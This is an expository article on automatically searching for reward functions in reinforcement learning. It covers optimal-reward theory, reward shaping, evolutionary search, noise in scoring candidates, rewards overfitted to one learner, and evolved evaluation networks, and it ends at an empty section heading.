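# Evolutionary search for reward functions in reinforcement learning: early methods, computational cost and reliance on reward templates

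## Reward functions, fitness and the case for searching

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number given after each action and calculated by a rule called the reward function. Usually a person writes this rule, trains a program with it, and revises it after seeing how the program behaves. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to automate this work with evolutionary search. A second program generates many candidate reward functions, trains a learner with each, keeps the candidates whose learners did best, and makes new candidates from them. This takes a lot of computation because each candidate needs its own training run. In many versions, a person still chooses the form of the reward function beforehand, and the search only sets some of the numbers in it.

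Even experts often make mistakes when they write reward functions by hand. Booth, Knox and colleagues reported in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) that 92% of 24 expert practitioners had arrived at their latest reward function by trial and error. They then asked 30 experts to write a reward function for a small grid game, and 53% wrote one that failed to encode the task, meaning that a learner that maximised it perfectly would have behaved in a way the expert did not intend.

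### Agents, returns and Q-learning

In reinforcement learning, a learner called the agent acts on an environment. At each environment step, the agent observes a state s and takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′, and the agent receives a reward r. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

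The example used throughout comes from *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010), which places a simulated bird in a three-by-three grid. Walls separate the rows into dead-end corridors, and the bird can change rows only in the left-hand column. A worm lies at the right-hand end of one corridor. The bird can move in four directions or eat, and when it eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The state consists of the bird's square, the worm's square and whether the bird is hungry. The obvious reward function gives 1 for eating a worm and 0 for everything else.

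An agent does not try to maximise the next reward but the return, the sum of rewards over time. Most algorithms discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a worm that the bird eats six steps from now adds 0.99⁶, or about 0.94, to the return, so the discount favours short routes.

Q-learning is one of the simplest ways to learn a policy. The agent keeps a table of Q-values, where Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every step it corrects one entry:

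Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

The learning rate α sets how much the old estimate changes in response to new evidence, and the maximum is taken over the actions b available in the next state. Suppose the bird starts with a table of zeros, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. The first time it eats, the entry for eating in that state rises from 0 to 0.1. The next time a worm lies in the same place and the bird steps onto its square, the entry for that step rises to 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.0099, although the step itself earned no reward. Repeated updates raise the values of earlier steps in the same way, one square at a time. The agent usually picks the action with the highest Q-value, but with a small probability ε it acts at random, because otherwise it might never find anything better than its current behaviour.

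Until the agent gets its first worm, every entry in the table is zero, so the table provides no guidance. Rewards given only for success generally have this weakness, which is usually why designers reward other things as well.

### The designer's score and the agent's reward

Once a designer rewards anything other than the goal, the reward no longer measures what the designer wants. It then helps to distinguish the fitness measure from the reward function. The fitness measure is the designer's own score for a whole stretch of behaviour, such as the number of worms eaten in a lifetime. The reward function produces the numbers from which the agent learns. Standard practice uses one function for both, but the mathematics of reinforcement learning does not require this.

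Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, built a definition on this separation. Their model was biological: evolution selects animals for reproductive success, but what it wires into them is a liking for food, or for exploring. A good reward, on their account, is whatever reward leads an agent that learns from it to high fitness. In 2010 Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the definition as a formula:

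r\*_A = arg max over r_A ∈ R_A of 𝔼_{E∼P} 𝔼_{h∼⟨A(r_A), E⟩} [ F(h) ]

The formula is easiest to read from the right. F is the fitness measure, and h is a history, the full record of one agent's lifetime, including the early period when it performs badly. ⟨A(r_A), E⟩ stands for agent A learning with reward function r_A in environment E. Because this process involves chance, the inner expectation 𝔼 averages over the histories that might result. The outer expectation averages over environments drawn from a distribution P; for the bird, these might be grids with different layouts. R_A is the space of reward functions under consideration for this agent, and "arg max" picks the function in that space with the highest average fitness, which is the optimal reward, r\*_A.

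The formula contains one search inside another. In the inner loop, the agent searches for a good policy with one candidate reward held fixed, and the outer loop searches R_A for a good reward. The subscript A matters because the optimal reward depends on the learner and its settings. Booth and colleagues ranked thousands of reward functions by the performance of the agents that learned from them. When they changed the algorithm, the learning rate or the discount factor and ranked the functions again, the rankings were largely uncorrelated.

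If R_A contains a reward function that gives the agent fitness as it accrues, the optimal reward function in R_A is by definition at least as good. This alone doesn't justify a search, because the best reward might be the fitness measure itself, and a real search finds only an approximation to the optimum. Whether another reward function can improve on fitness depends on the agent.

### Why a limited agent may need a different reward

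An agent with unlimited computation that made perfect use of its experience would achieve the highest attainable fitness if the designer gave it fitness as its reward, so no other reward could improve on that. Sorg and colleagues offered this as a conjecture, and Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, stated it outright. Real agents fall short of this ideal because they look only a few moves ahead, cannot see everything that matters, or run out of time before they have learned. A different reward can partly make up for such a limitation, and which reward helps depends on the limitation.

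The bird's grid was a test of this. In the experiment the bird does not use Q-learning; it builds a model of the grid from experience and plans d steps ahead with it. Eight steps of look-ahead are enough to foresee the next worm from anywhere. With fewer, there are squares from which every plan appears to be worth nothing, and there the bird picks its moves at random. Sorg and colleagues gave it a second reward term:

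reward = β_E × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β_c × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took this action in this state. The second term is close to 1 if the bird hasn't taken the action for a long time and 0 if it has just taken it, so a positive β_c encourages the bird to search the grid methodically when it has no worm in view. Setting β_E = 1 and β_c = 0 gives the plain worm reward.

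For each planning depth from 0 to 9, they searched for the best pair of numbers, judging each pair by the bird's intake over 10,000 steps. They then compared the winner with the plain reward over 200,000 steps and 200 repetitions. At depth 0 the bird does not plan, and it wanders at random with either reward. At the depths in between, the gain was large, and at some of them a bird with the better reward did at least as well as a bird with the plain reward and two more steps of look-ahead. From depth 8 upwards the plain reward is already optimal and the extra term adds nothing, which suggests that the benefit depends on the bird's limited planning rather than on a general advantage of the new term.

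A variant shows how badly fitness can serve as a reward. The bird now plans without any limit on depth but sees the worm only when standing on it. With the fitness-based reward, it ate 0.0000086 worms per step, or one in roughly 116,000 steps, far below the 0.0060 of a bird that moves at random. Presumably it kept relying on a model that was wrong about where food appears. The best reward found had β_E = 0.147 and β_c = 0.989, so it gave nearly seven times as much for a long-neglected action as for eating the worm, a ratio few designers would have chosen. With that reward, the bird ate 0.0745 worms per step, against 0.1153 for a reference agent that keeps track of where the worm might be.

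A short lifetime can also change which reward works best, and Sorg gives the clearest example. A Q-learning agent lives in a six-by-six grid with worms in one corner and fish in another. Eating a worm is worth 0.04 to the designer and eating a fish 1.0, but to catch a fish the agent must carry a worm across the grid without eating it, which takes about 12,000 steps to learn. Sorg searched for the best reward separately for each lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward strongly favored eating worms and penalized eating fish. The agent could have learned to fish in that time, but would have had too few steps left to benefit from it. From 26,000 steps on, the best reward penalized eating worms and favored eating fish. When Sorg kept the designer's values for worms and fish and tuned only a constant added to all rewards, switching to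 fishing became worthwhile only at 40,000 steps.

These environments are small, and the researchers designed most of them to expose a particular limit. Sorg and colleagues also ran one test on a problem they had not designed, the acrobot, in which a two-link arm must swing its tip above a line. Adding a reward term for the tip's height improved a Q-learning agent's performance at every resolution of its state representation except the coarsest.

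A thoughtful designer can sometimes guess part of a reward function without a search. In two further grids, where the bird's model was faulty in one spot, Sorg and colleagues correctly predicted the sign of each term but had no clear intuition about the sizes. When they rounded the numbers the search had found to 0.25, −1 and 0.05, the bird did about as well in both grids. They therefore needed the search to find the right region, but in that case the exact values within it mattered little. They mattered much more in the Hungry-Thirsty experiment of Singh and colleagues, where only a narrow band of penalties for thirst beat the rewards that ignored thirst.

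### Shaping: changing the reward but not the goal

Reward shaping, a more cautious approach, also adds to the reward, but only in ways that don't change what the agent should finally do. Careless additions can lead the agent away from its task. Sorg recounts how Randløv and Alstrøm, in 1998, trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and gave it a small reward for travelling in the right direction. Because there was no matching penalty for travelling in the wrong direction, the agent rode in circles, collecting the reward again and again.

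Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of addition that avoids this. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays for every move from s to s′ the discounted change in potential:

extra reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The terms cancel in pairs, so after n steps the discounted extras add up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as n grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent began. All policies gain or lose the same amount, so the best policy stays the best, and riding in circles earns no more extra reward than any other route. Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other change except multiplying the reward by a positive constant may make a worse policy score best. *Invariance in Policy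 Optimisation* (2022) later extended this result by characterising the full set of reward changes that leave a given task's optimal policies unchanged.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learning agents. One receives a potential-based shaping reward, and the other receives no shaping reward but starts with Φ(s) added to every Q-value for state s. Given the same experiences, the two agents make identical updates to their Q-values, and under the usual rules for choosing actions they also behave identically. For such agents, a search confined to these shaping rewards is therefore equivalent to a search over initial Q-values.

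The guarantee covers the best policy, which a limited agent may never reach. Suppose the potential on the bird's grid is minus the number of moves to the worm, with γ = 0.99. A step from distance 4 to distance 3 earns 0.99 × (−3) + 4 = 1.03, so even a bird that looks only one step ahead walks straight to the worm. Once there, it would earn 1 by eating, but the next worm appears five or six moves away, and the fall in potential subtracts at least 4.95. Bumping into the wall gives a reward of 0, so the bird stays on the worm and bumps into the wall for ever. With the potential multiplied by 0.1, the bird eats, although both potentials leave the best policy unchanged.

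Shaping preserves the designer's ordering of policies and relies on the agent to find the best one. The optimal reward is judged only by the fitness the agent achieves, so it need not preserve that ordering, as the punishment for eating fish shows. Sorg's dissertation also reports agents for which even the best shaping reward falls short of the optimal one. However, when the search is not restricted to shaping rewards, only the fitness score can rule out a reward that encourages the wrong behaviour.

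### Searching by evolution

The definition of the optimal reward does not specify how to search for it. Singh and colleagues tried almost every reward on a coarse grid of values, which works when there are few numbers to set. If each number can take ten values, three numbers give a thousand candidate rewards and ten numbers give ten billion, and each candidate requires a separate training run. An evolutionary algorithm tests only a small part of this space and concentrates on rewards similar to those that have worked so far. The generic algorithm has five steps.

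1. Create a population, the set of candidates that the search holds at one time. The first population is usually random. For the bird, each candidate is a pair of numbers (β_E, β_c).
2. Score every candidate. Train an agent with that reward and record the fitness of its behaviour. This step is the inner loop, and it takes nearly all the computation.
3. Select parents. Candidates with higher scores have a better chance of passing into the next round, while the weakest drop out.
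4. Make new candidates from the parents. Mutation alters one parent a little, for instance from (1.0, 0.2) to (1.0, 0.3). Crossover combines parts of two, so that (1.0, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9) might produce (0.1, 0.2) or (1.0, 0.9).
5. Replace the old population with the new one and return to step 2. One round of scoring, selection and variation is a generation. The search stops after a set number of generations, or when the scores no longer rise, and returns the best candidate it has found.

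The algorithm needs only a way to score candidates and a way to alter them. It does not need the derivative of fitness with respect to β_c, which would be hard to obtain because fitness is measured only after an entire training run. Candidates can be lists of numbers or, in genetic programming, whole programs. But scores vary by chance between training runs, so selection can replace a good reward function with a mediocre one whose agent happened to find food early.

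## Scoring a candidate reward by training an agent with it

The procedure below scores one candidate reward. It follows the procedure Singh and colleagues used in 2009 for Q-learning agents with learning rate α and exploration rate ε. As before, P is the distribution of environments, F is the fitness measure and h is the record of one lifetime.

```
score(r, α, ε):
    total = 0
    repeat N times:
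        draw an environment E from P
        create a new agent with a fresh Q-table
        let the agent live for T steps in E, learning from reward r
        h = the record of that lifetime
        total = total + F(h)
    return total / N

score(r) = the highest score(r, α, ε) on a coarse grid of α and ε
```

Each pass through the loop is one lifetime. The reward function stays the same, but the agent starts each lifetime with a table of values close to zero, so nothing it learned from another candidate or in another environment carries over. The environment changes between lifetimes. For example, the food may be in a different corner. The average fitness over N lifetimes estimates the expected fitness in the definition of the optimal reward. A reward that worked only with food in the top left corner would have a low average. To get a high average, a reward has to suit what the environments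 have in common, while the agent learns the details of its own environment during its lifetime.

Because F(h) covers the whole lifetime, a reward that leads to fast learning scores well. Later systems often train the agent first and then measure the trained policy separately. The last version of the policy is not always the best, so these systems need a rule for choosing which version to measure. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared systems in which a language model writes the candidate rewards. Of the 30 design choices it tested, only four clearly helped. One was to save copies of the policy during training and measure the copy with the highest return under the candidate reward, instead of the last copy.

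The final line of the procedure gives each candidate reward the learning rate and exploration rate that suit it best. Otherwise, a good reward could lose only because the chosen learning rate suited another reward better.

### The exhaustive search of 2009

Singh and colleagues applied this procedure to every reward function on a grid of values. They wanted to show what good rewards look like and left the efficiency of the search for later. Both experiments use a six-by-six grid world. Walls with gaps divide it into four rooms, and the agent's moves sometimes fail.

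In the Hungry-Thirsty experiment, one corner has food and another has water, and both stay in place for the agent's lifetime of 75,000 steps. The agent can move, eat or drink. Eating relieves its hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step, so the agent must keep going back to the water to keep eating.

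A candidate reward in this experiment consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The search covered 3,240 reward functions with values between −1 and 1, which works out at seven or eight values per number on average. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, thirst lowers the agent's reward by an extra 0.04 per step, although drinking earns no fitness. Nobody had programmed the usefulness of water into the search; the penalty emerged because agents that received it ate more. It probably helps because it lets the agent benefit from a drink immediately. If only eating brought reward, a drink would lead to reward only after a walk to the food, and Q-learning would have to carry that value back to the water one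 step at a time.

Every reward function that beat the best one that ignored thirst included a penalty for thirst, and performance was highest with a penalty of 0.04. With larger penalties, the agent spent much more of its life free of thirst but ate too rarely. Booth and colleagues report an example of this problem from their study of experts, who worked on a modified version of the task. One participant's reward function gave −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. When food and water were in opposite corners, the best policy for that reward was to stay at the water, hungry but never thirsty.

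The simplest reward, a positive number when the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise, did very badly. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the starting values in the Q-table. If hungry steps have a small negative reward, the values of actions the agent has tried soon fall below zero. Untried actions still have values near zero, so the agent tries them. This doesn't happen with a reward of 0. Part of the benefit of a searched reward can therefore come from better exploration, which a designer could also get by starting the table with higher values.

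The second experiment, Boxes, replaces the food and water with two boxes in two of the four corners. When the agent opens a closed box, the box is half-open for one step and then fully open. Any food inside then escapes, so the agent must eat during the half-open step. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 at each step. Each meal adds 1 to fitness and relieves hunger for one step.

Singh and colleagues ran this experiment in two conditions. In the constant condition, the agent lives for 10,000 steps and every closed box contains food. In the step condition, it lives for 20,000 steps and the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000, so no reward function can produce any fitness during that time.

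Here the reward depends on hunger and on the state of the two boxes, which gives seven combinations that can actually occur. The search tested 54,000 reward functions, fewer than five values per number on average. The journal version by Singh and colleagues, from 2010, lists the winners. For comparison, it also gives the best fitness-based rewards, which have one value for having just eaten and another for everything else:

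| Situation | Constant: best | Constant: fitness-based | Step: best | Step: fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
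| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In both conditions, the best reward function gives a higher reward for a hungry step with a half-open box than for any other hungry step, so the agent has a reason to open boxes whether or not they contain food. In the step condition, the agent spends the first 10,000 steps learning where the boxes are and how to open them. When food appears, it starts eating immediately and its fitness rises at a nearly constant rate. An agent with the fitness-based reward starts more slowly because it still has to learn that opening a box leads to food.

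The best rewards also give a higher value to eating when both boxes are open. An agent trained with them runs back and forth between the boxes and eats from each. This is usually the better strategy, since an open box takes 10 steps on average to close and the walk between boxes takes fewer. With the fitness-based reward, the agent mostly stays beside one box and waits. Agents trained with some other candidates keep both boxes open even more of the time but spend too little time eating.

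These two searches are the baseline for the evolutionary methods in later sections. They need a lot of computation, since running every Hungry-Thirsty candidate for just one lifetime takes 243 million environment steps in total. Singh and colleagues also narrowed the searches beforehand by choosing which features the reward could depend on, and they picked the values for Boxes after trying various rewards there themselves. Each search was exhaustive only within its grid of candidate rewards, and a better reward may lie between the grid points.

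### Noise and retesting

Two agents that learn from the same reward rarely achieve the same fitness, because they may live in different environments, fail at different moves, explore in different directions and start with slightly different Q-tables. Averaging fitness over N independent lifetimes divides the standard deviation of the score by √N, so halving it takes four times as many lifetimes.

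When a search selects the candidate with the highest score, the remaining noise means that this score tends to overestimate the candidate's true fitness, a bias known as the winner's curse. Suppose that a search scores 1,000 candidates, all with a true fitness of 100, and that the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will score around 132, but it would average 100 in a new test. The bias grows with the number of candidates, from about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 candidates to about 3.9 for 10,000.

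Noise also makes a search miss good candidates. Suppose the true fitness of the 1,000 candidates varies too, with a standard deviation of 10 around a mean of 100. The winner will score about 146, but half of its lead over the mean is luck, so its true fitness will average about 123. The best candidate in the set has a true fitness of about 132, but the search will probably not select it. Giving each candidate four lifetimes instead of one raises the winner's true fitness to about 129. Using the same computation to test 4,000 candidates for one lifetime each raises it only to about 126. If the scores had very little noise, the extra candidates would help more than the extra lifetimes.

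The 2009 procedure has a second source of this bias, because it keeps the highest score over several learning rates and exploration rates. But luck is unlikely to explain the thirst penalty. All the reward functions that beat those ignoring thirst penalised it, whereas if luck had produced their high scores, some would have rewarded it.

The remedy is to train new agents with the leading candidates, using new random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random-number generator), and to report only the new scores. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) gives results from before and after such a retest. It compares random search with CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that adapts the size and direction of its mutations as it runs. During the search, each score came from three seeds per training task. The retest used ten new seeds per task for the three finalists from each method.

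All three CMA-ES finalists scored lower in the retest, by between 0.096 and 0.179. Before the retest, the best CMA-ES candidate led the best random-search candidate by 0.707 to 0.610 on three-seed scores, which alone would have made the evolutionary method look clearly better. After the retest, the best random-search candidate led by 0.632 to 0.596, and a different CMA-ES candidate scored highest of the three.

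The winner's curse explains well why the CMA-ES scores fell on retesting, but not why the scores of all three random-search finalists rose, by between 0.022 and 0.108. Selected scores should fall on average whichever method produced them. The paper suggests another explanation, that the two methods were retested on different seeds and one set may have been easier. The retest scores are not free of bias either, because they were used to choose the winning finalist. An unbiased score for the winner would require a third set of seeds.

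A search can also find a good reward by luck, and retesting that reward does not show whether another search would do as well. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) dealt with both problems in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*. They scored each candidate on three seeds, ran every search five times, and retrained the winner of each run with ten additional seeds. In *WATERFALL* (2026), a language model writes ten candidate rewards using one seed, and agents are trained on them using other seeds. Each candidate gets ten training runs in three of the four environments and five in the other. Since the ten candidates stay the same, the spread of the learning curves reflects luck in training but not in what the language model wrote.

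### Rewards that fit only one learner

A reward may really be the best one for the agent used in the search but a poor choice for another agent, and new seeds cannot correct this error. Booth and colleagues call a reward function overfitted to a learning algorithm and its settings if it does better than some alternative with them but worse than that alternative across a wider range of algorithms and settings.

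They tested this on their version of Hungry-Thirsty, which has many episodes of 200 steps instead of one long lifetime. Each of the four reward numbers could take nine values. Removing combinations that obviously encouraged the wrong behaviour left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten Q-learning agents with each for 2,000 episodes and ranked the reward functions by the number of steps the agents spent without hunger. Then they changed one setting of the learner and repeated the experiment.

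They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. τ was 0.07 between the rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, so, ignoring ties, a random pair of reward functions had only about a 53.5% chance of being in the same order in both. τ was 0.04 between 0.99 and 0.5, 0.12 between 0.8 and 0.5, and 0.11 between two learning rates.

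Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues tested this with 107 reward functions that their human experts had written, because training a neural network on all 5,196 would have taken too long. They compared Q-learning with three algorithms that use neural networks: DDQN, a variant of Q-learning, and A2C and PPO, which adjust the policy directly. The rankings for A2C and PPO had a τ of 0.25. For the other five pairs of algorithms, τ was between −0.08 and 0.13.

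Some of this is noise, because with only ten agents per reward function, chance reorders candidates that perform about equally well, which lowers τ even if the learner makes no difference. The reruns of individual reward functions are stronger evidence. One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 new trials, agents trained with it averaged about 13,000 steps without hunger with a discount factor of 0.99 and about 94,000 with 0.8.

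Another reward gave −0.1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.2 for being only hungry, 0.5 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. In the first ten trials, it led to 232,055 steps without hunger with DDQN and only 107 with A2C. Booth and colleagues selected it for 30 new trials because this gap was so large. The intervals they report for the new trials centre on about 139,000 steps with DDQN and 15,000 with A2C. The choice of algorithm still matters for this reward, but selecting the reward for its large gap had made the gap look nearly twice as big.

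The same experiments suggest that the thirst penalty of 2009 suits one learner in one setting rather than the task in general. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best of the 5,196 reward functions gave −0.05 for hunger and 0.5 for no hunger, whether or not the agent was thirsty. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 gave 1 for no hunger and 0 otherwise, which is the plain reward that had done badly in 2009. However, the two sets of experiments differ in the length of the agent's life and in other details, and the smallest thirst penalty among the 5,196 was 0.05, so that search could have missed a narrow peak at 0.04.

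People overfit their rewards as well. In the study of experts, 22 participants tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid at least in the easier layouts. Booth and colleagues retrained agents with every reward function these participants had tried, using DDQN, PPO and A2C with standard settings. For 15 of the 22, a reward function they had discarded did much better than their final choice with at least one of the algorithms. One participant discarded a reward function that scored about 138,000 with DDQN and submitted one that scored about 1,000.

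One response is to search for the reward and the learner's settings together. The 2009 procedure did this on a small scale by trying several values of α and ε for every candidate. Dierkes and colleagues did it on a larger scale, but first they checked how strongly the two depend on each other in LunarLander, a simulated landing task whose reward has separate weights for distance, speed and tilt. They varied one weight and one PPO setting at a time, with 100 values of each and ten training runs for every combination. The best weight for distance changed greatly with the learner's settings, the best weight for speed changed less, and the best weight for tilt hardly changed.

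They then compared tuning only the reward weights, only the learner's settings, or both. In a task where a simulated humanoid robot has to walk as far as possible, the median scores with PPO were 4,464 for the weights alone, 4,826 for the settings alone and 5,433 for both. With SAC, another neural-network algorithm, they were 5,284, 4,881 and 6,033. Tuning the settings alone therefore worked better than tuning the weights alone with PPO, but worse with SAC. Joint tuning also helped in a task where a robot arm wipes a table, but mostly did not improve results further in the two easier tasks. Such a search finds a reward and learner that work better together, but the reward may not work with any other learner.

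The learner also determines how well a search can distinguish between candidates. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* uses PPO with standard settings and a modest training budget for ten robot-arm tasks, because a stronger learner solves several of them with almost any reasonable reward. All candidates then score close to the maximum, and the choice between them depends mostly on noise. The same problem occurs when the learner is too weak to succeed with any candidate, because all the scores are then close to the minimum.

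## Early experiments that evolved the numbers in a reward

Evolutionary search can represent a candidate reward function as a list of numbers, as the exhaustive searches of 2009 did, and treat that list as the candidate's genome. In the simplest case, the numbers are entries in a table, such as the four rewards in the Hungry-Thirsty experiment. They can also be the weights of a small neural network that calculates a reward from the agent's observations. Unlike a table, which needs an entry for every combination of conditions, a network can assign a reward to a situation that no agent has met before, but its weights are harder to interpret.

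### One generation, step by step

Take a population of three candidates for the Hungry-Thirsty task. The fitness scores here are invented.

| Candidate | Hungry and thirsty | Only hungry | Only thirsty | Neither | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 600 |
| B | −0.30 | −0.02 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 300 |
| C | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 100 |

For a hungry agent, A ignores thirst, B penalises it by 0.28, which is too much, and C rewards it.

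The algorithm then chooses parents. *Embodied Evolution of Learning Ability* (Elfwing, 2007) describes two common ways to do this. In roulette-wheel selection, a candidate's chance of becoming a parent is its share of the total fitness, which is 60% for A, 30% for B and 10% for C. In tournament selection, the algorithm draws a few candidates at random and keeps the best of them. If it draws two of these three, A wins two times in three, B one time in three, and C never. Tournament selection depends only on the order of the scores, but roulette-wheel selection also depends on their size. If every score were 1,000 higher, A's chance on the wheel would drop to 40% and C's would rise to 27.5%, while the tournament odds would stay the same.

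Suppose A and B become parents. One-point crossover cuts both lists at the same place and swaps everything after the cut. If the cut comes after the first number, the children are (−0.10, −0.02, 0.5, 0.4) and (−0.30, −0.10, 0.8, 0.8). The first child penalises thirst by 0.08, which is far less than B does but more than A, which has no penalty. Mutation then happens to change the first child's first number from −0.10 to −0.06, which reduces the penalty to 0.04, the best value from 2009. The next population could consist of the two children and an unchanged copy of A. New agents learn from each list, and the cycle repeats.

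Crossover can also combine two good parents into a worse child. Multiplying a reward function by a positive constant leaves the best policy unchanged, so the winning reward function from 2009, (−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5), encodes the same task as (−0.005, −0.001, 0.1, 0.05). If crossover joins the first number of the smaller version to the last three of the larger one, the child is (−0.005, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5). It gives a hungry agent a higher reward when the agent is thirsty than when it is not, which neither parent does.

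### An inherited evaluation network

Ackley and Littman (1992) ran the earliest of these experiments, without fitness scores. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, they asked whether agents could learn if natural selection was the only feedback. Their agents live in a grid world with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, trees to shelter in and walls to bump into. Agents that find food and stay out of danger live long enough to reproduce, and the others die.

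Each agent has two neural networks. The action network chooses its moves, and its weights change as the agent learns. The evaluation network turns the same observations into a single number for how good the present situation is, and its weights stay fixed for life. The genome encodes the weights of the evaluation network and the starting weights of the action network. After every step, the agent calculates its own reward from the change in evaluation:

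r = E(xₜ) − E(xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is what the agent observes at step t and E is the output of the evaluation network. A positive r makes the agent more likely to repeat its last action in a similar situation, and a negative r makes it less likely.

Ackley and Littman reported few of their settings. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the experiment with their own values, which make it possible to follow the process in detail. In their version, an agent can see four squares in each direction, and 28 numbers describe what it sees and its own condition. A plant three squares to the north gives an input of 0.67, which rises to 0.83 when the plant is two squares away. If the evaluation network has a positive weight for this input, a step towards the plant raises the evaluation, other things being equal,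 and the agent learns to approach plants. An agent with a negative weight learns to avoid plants and will probably starve before it can pass that weight on.

The judgement that plants are good therefore has to evolve through births and deaths. The review *Learning and evolution* explains why this could be useful. An individual receives information through its senses all its life, but that information indicates only very indirectly how well it is doing. Evolution may be able to turn it into a reinforcement signal, so that the individual can learn from every step instead of only contributing its death to selection.

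Ackley and Littman found that populations were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation with both learning and evolution than with either alone. They then let one well-adapted population run for millions of steps, far beyond the original time limit. Behaviour that agents had at first learned, such as approaching plants, gradually became innate. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. It happens because learning has drawbacks that an agent born with the right behaviour avoids.

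The long run also revealed a weakness of evolved rewards, which Ackley and Littman called shielding. Once the inherited action network is good enough, an agent can survive with a bad evaluation network, so natural selection no longer removes bad evaluation networks. A reward function taken from a thriving population may therefore be a poor one to learn from.

Ackley and Littman gave no confidence intervals or statistical tests for their comparison of learning and evolution. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran 4,000 trials for each kind of agent and recorded how long it took for the whole population to die out, stopping every trial at 2,000 steps:

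| Kind of agent | Mean survival in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random weights | 905 |
| Random walk | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Combining learning and evolution worked best again, but the evolved reward accounts for only a small part of the gain. Agents that learned without inheriting anything, presumably from evaluation networks with random weights, survived 109 steps longer than agents with fixed random weights. Evolution added another 61 steps, some of which may come from inherited starting behaviour rather than the inherited reward. Evolution without learning did worse than wandering at random. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the networks with short lists of soft if-then rules, agents that only learned survived for 1,149 steps, longer than neural agents with both learning and evolution. However, 2,000 steps may be too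 few for evolution to make much difference, since the effects that Ackley and Littman described took far longer to appear.

### Is an inherited evaluation a reward?

Singh and colleagues wrote in 2009 that they were searching for primary rewards, whereas Ackley and Littman had evolved secondary ones. Barto, Singh and Lewis explain in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that a primary reward has its effect through processes that evolution has hard-wired, as the taste of food does, while a secondary reward is something an animal has learned to associate with a primary reward. In reinforcement learning, the reward function supplies the primary rewards, and learned value estimates are the basis of secondary ones.

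The evaluation network partly fits both descriptions. It is primary in that it is innate and never changes during life. But it also acts as a value estimate, because it rates whole situations and the agent learns from the change between successive ratings. This change has the form of a potential-based shaping reward with γ = 1, except that there is no other reward for it to supplement. However, the agents of Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo use only the sign of the change, which weakens the protection that such rewards give against walking in circles. An agent that makes three small gains and then one large loss is encouraged three times and discouraged once.

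An experiment in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization* (Dabney and Barto, 2010) shows how much it matters whether an agent is rewarded with the values of states or with changes in those values. Dabney and Barto first calculated the true value of every state in a three-room grid with one goal. When they used these values directly as rewards, the agent did no better than with random negative rewards. It spent most of its time around a state that was not the goal, probably because it could collect a high reward there repeatedly. When they instead used the change in value from step to step and added the reward for reaching the goal, the agent did as well as with any reward they tested.

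### Three robots and a set of constraints

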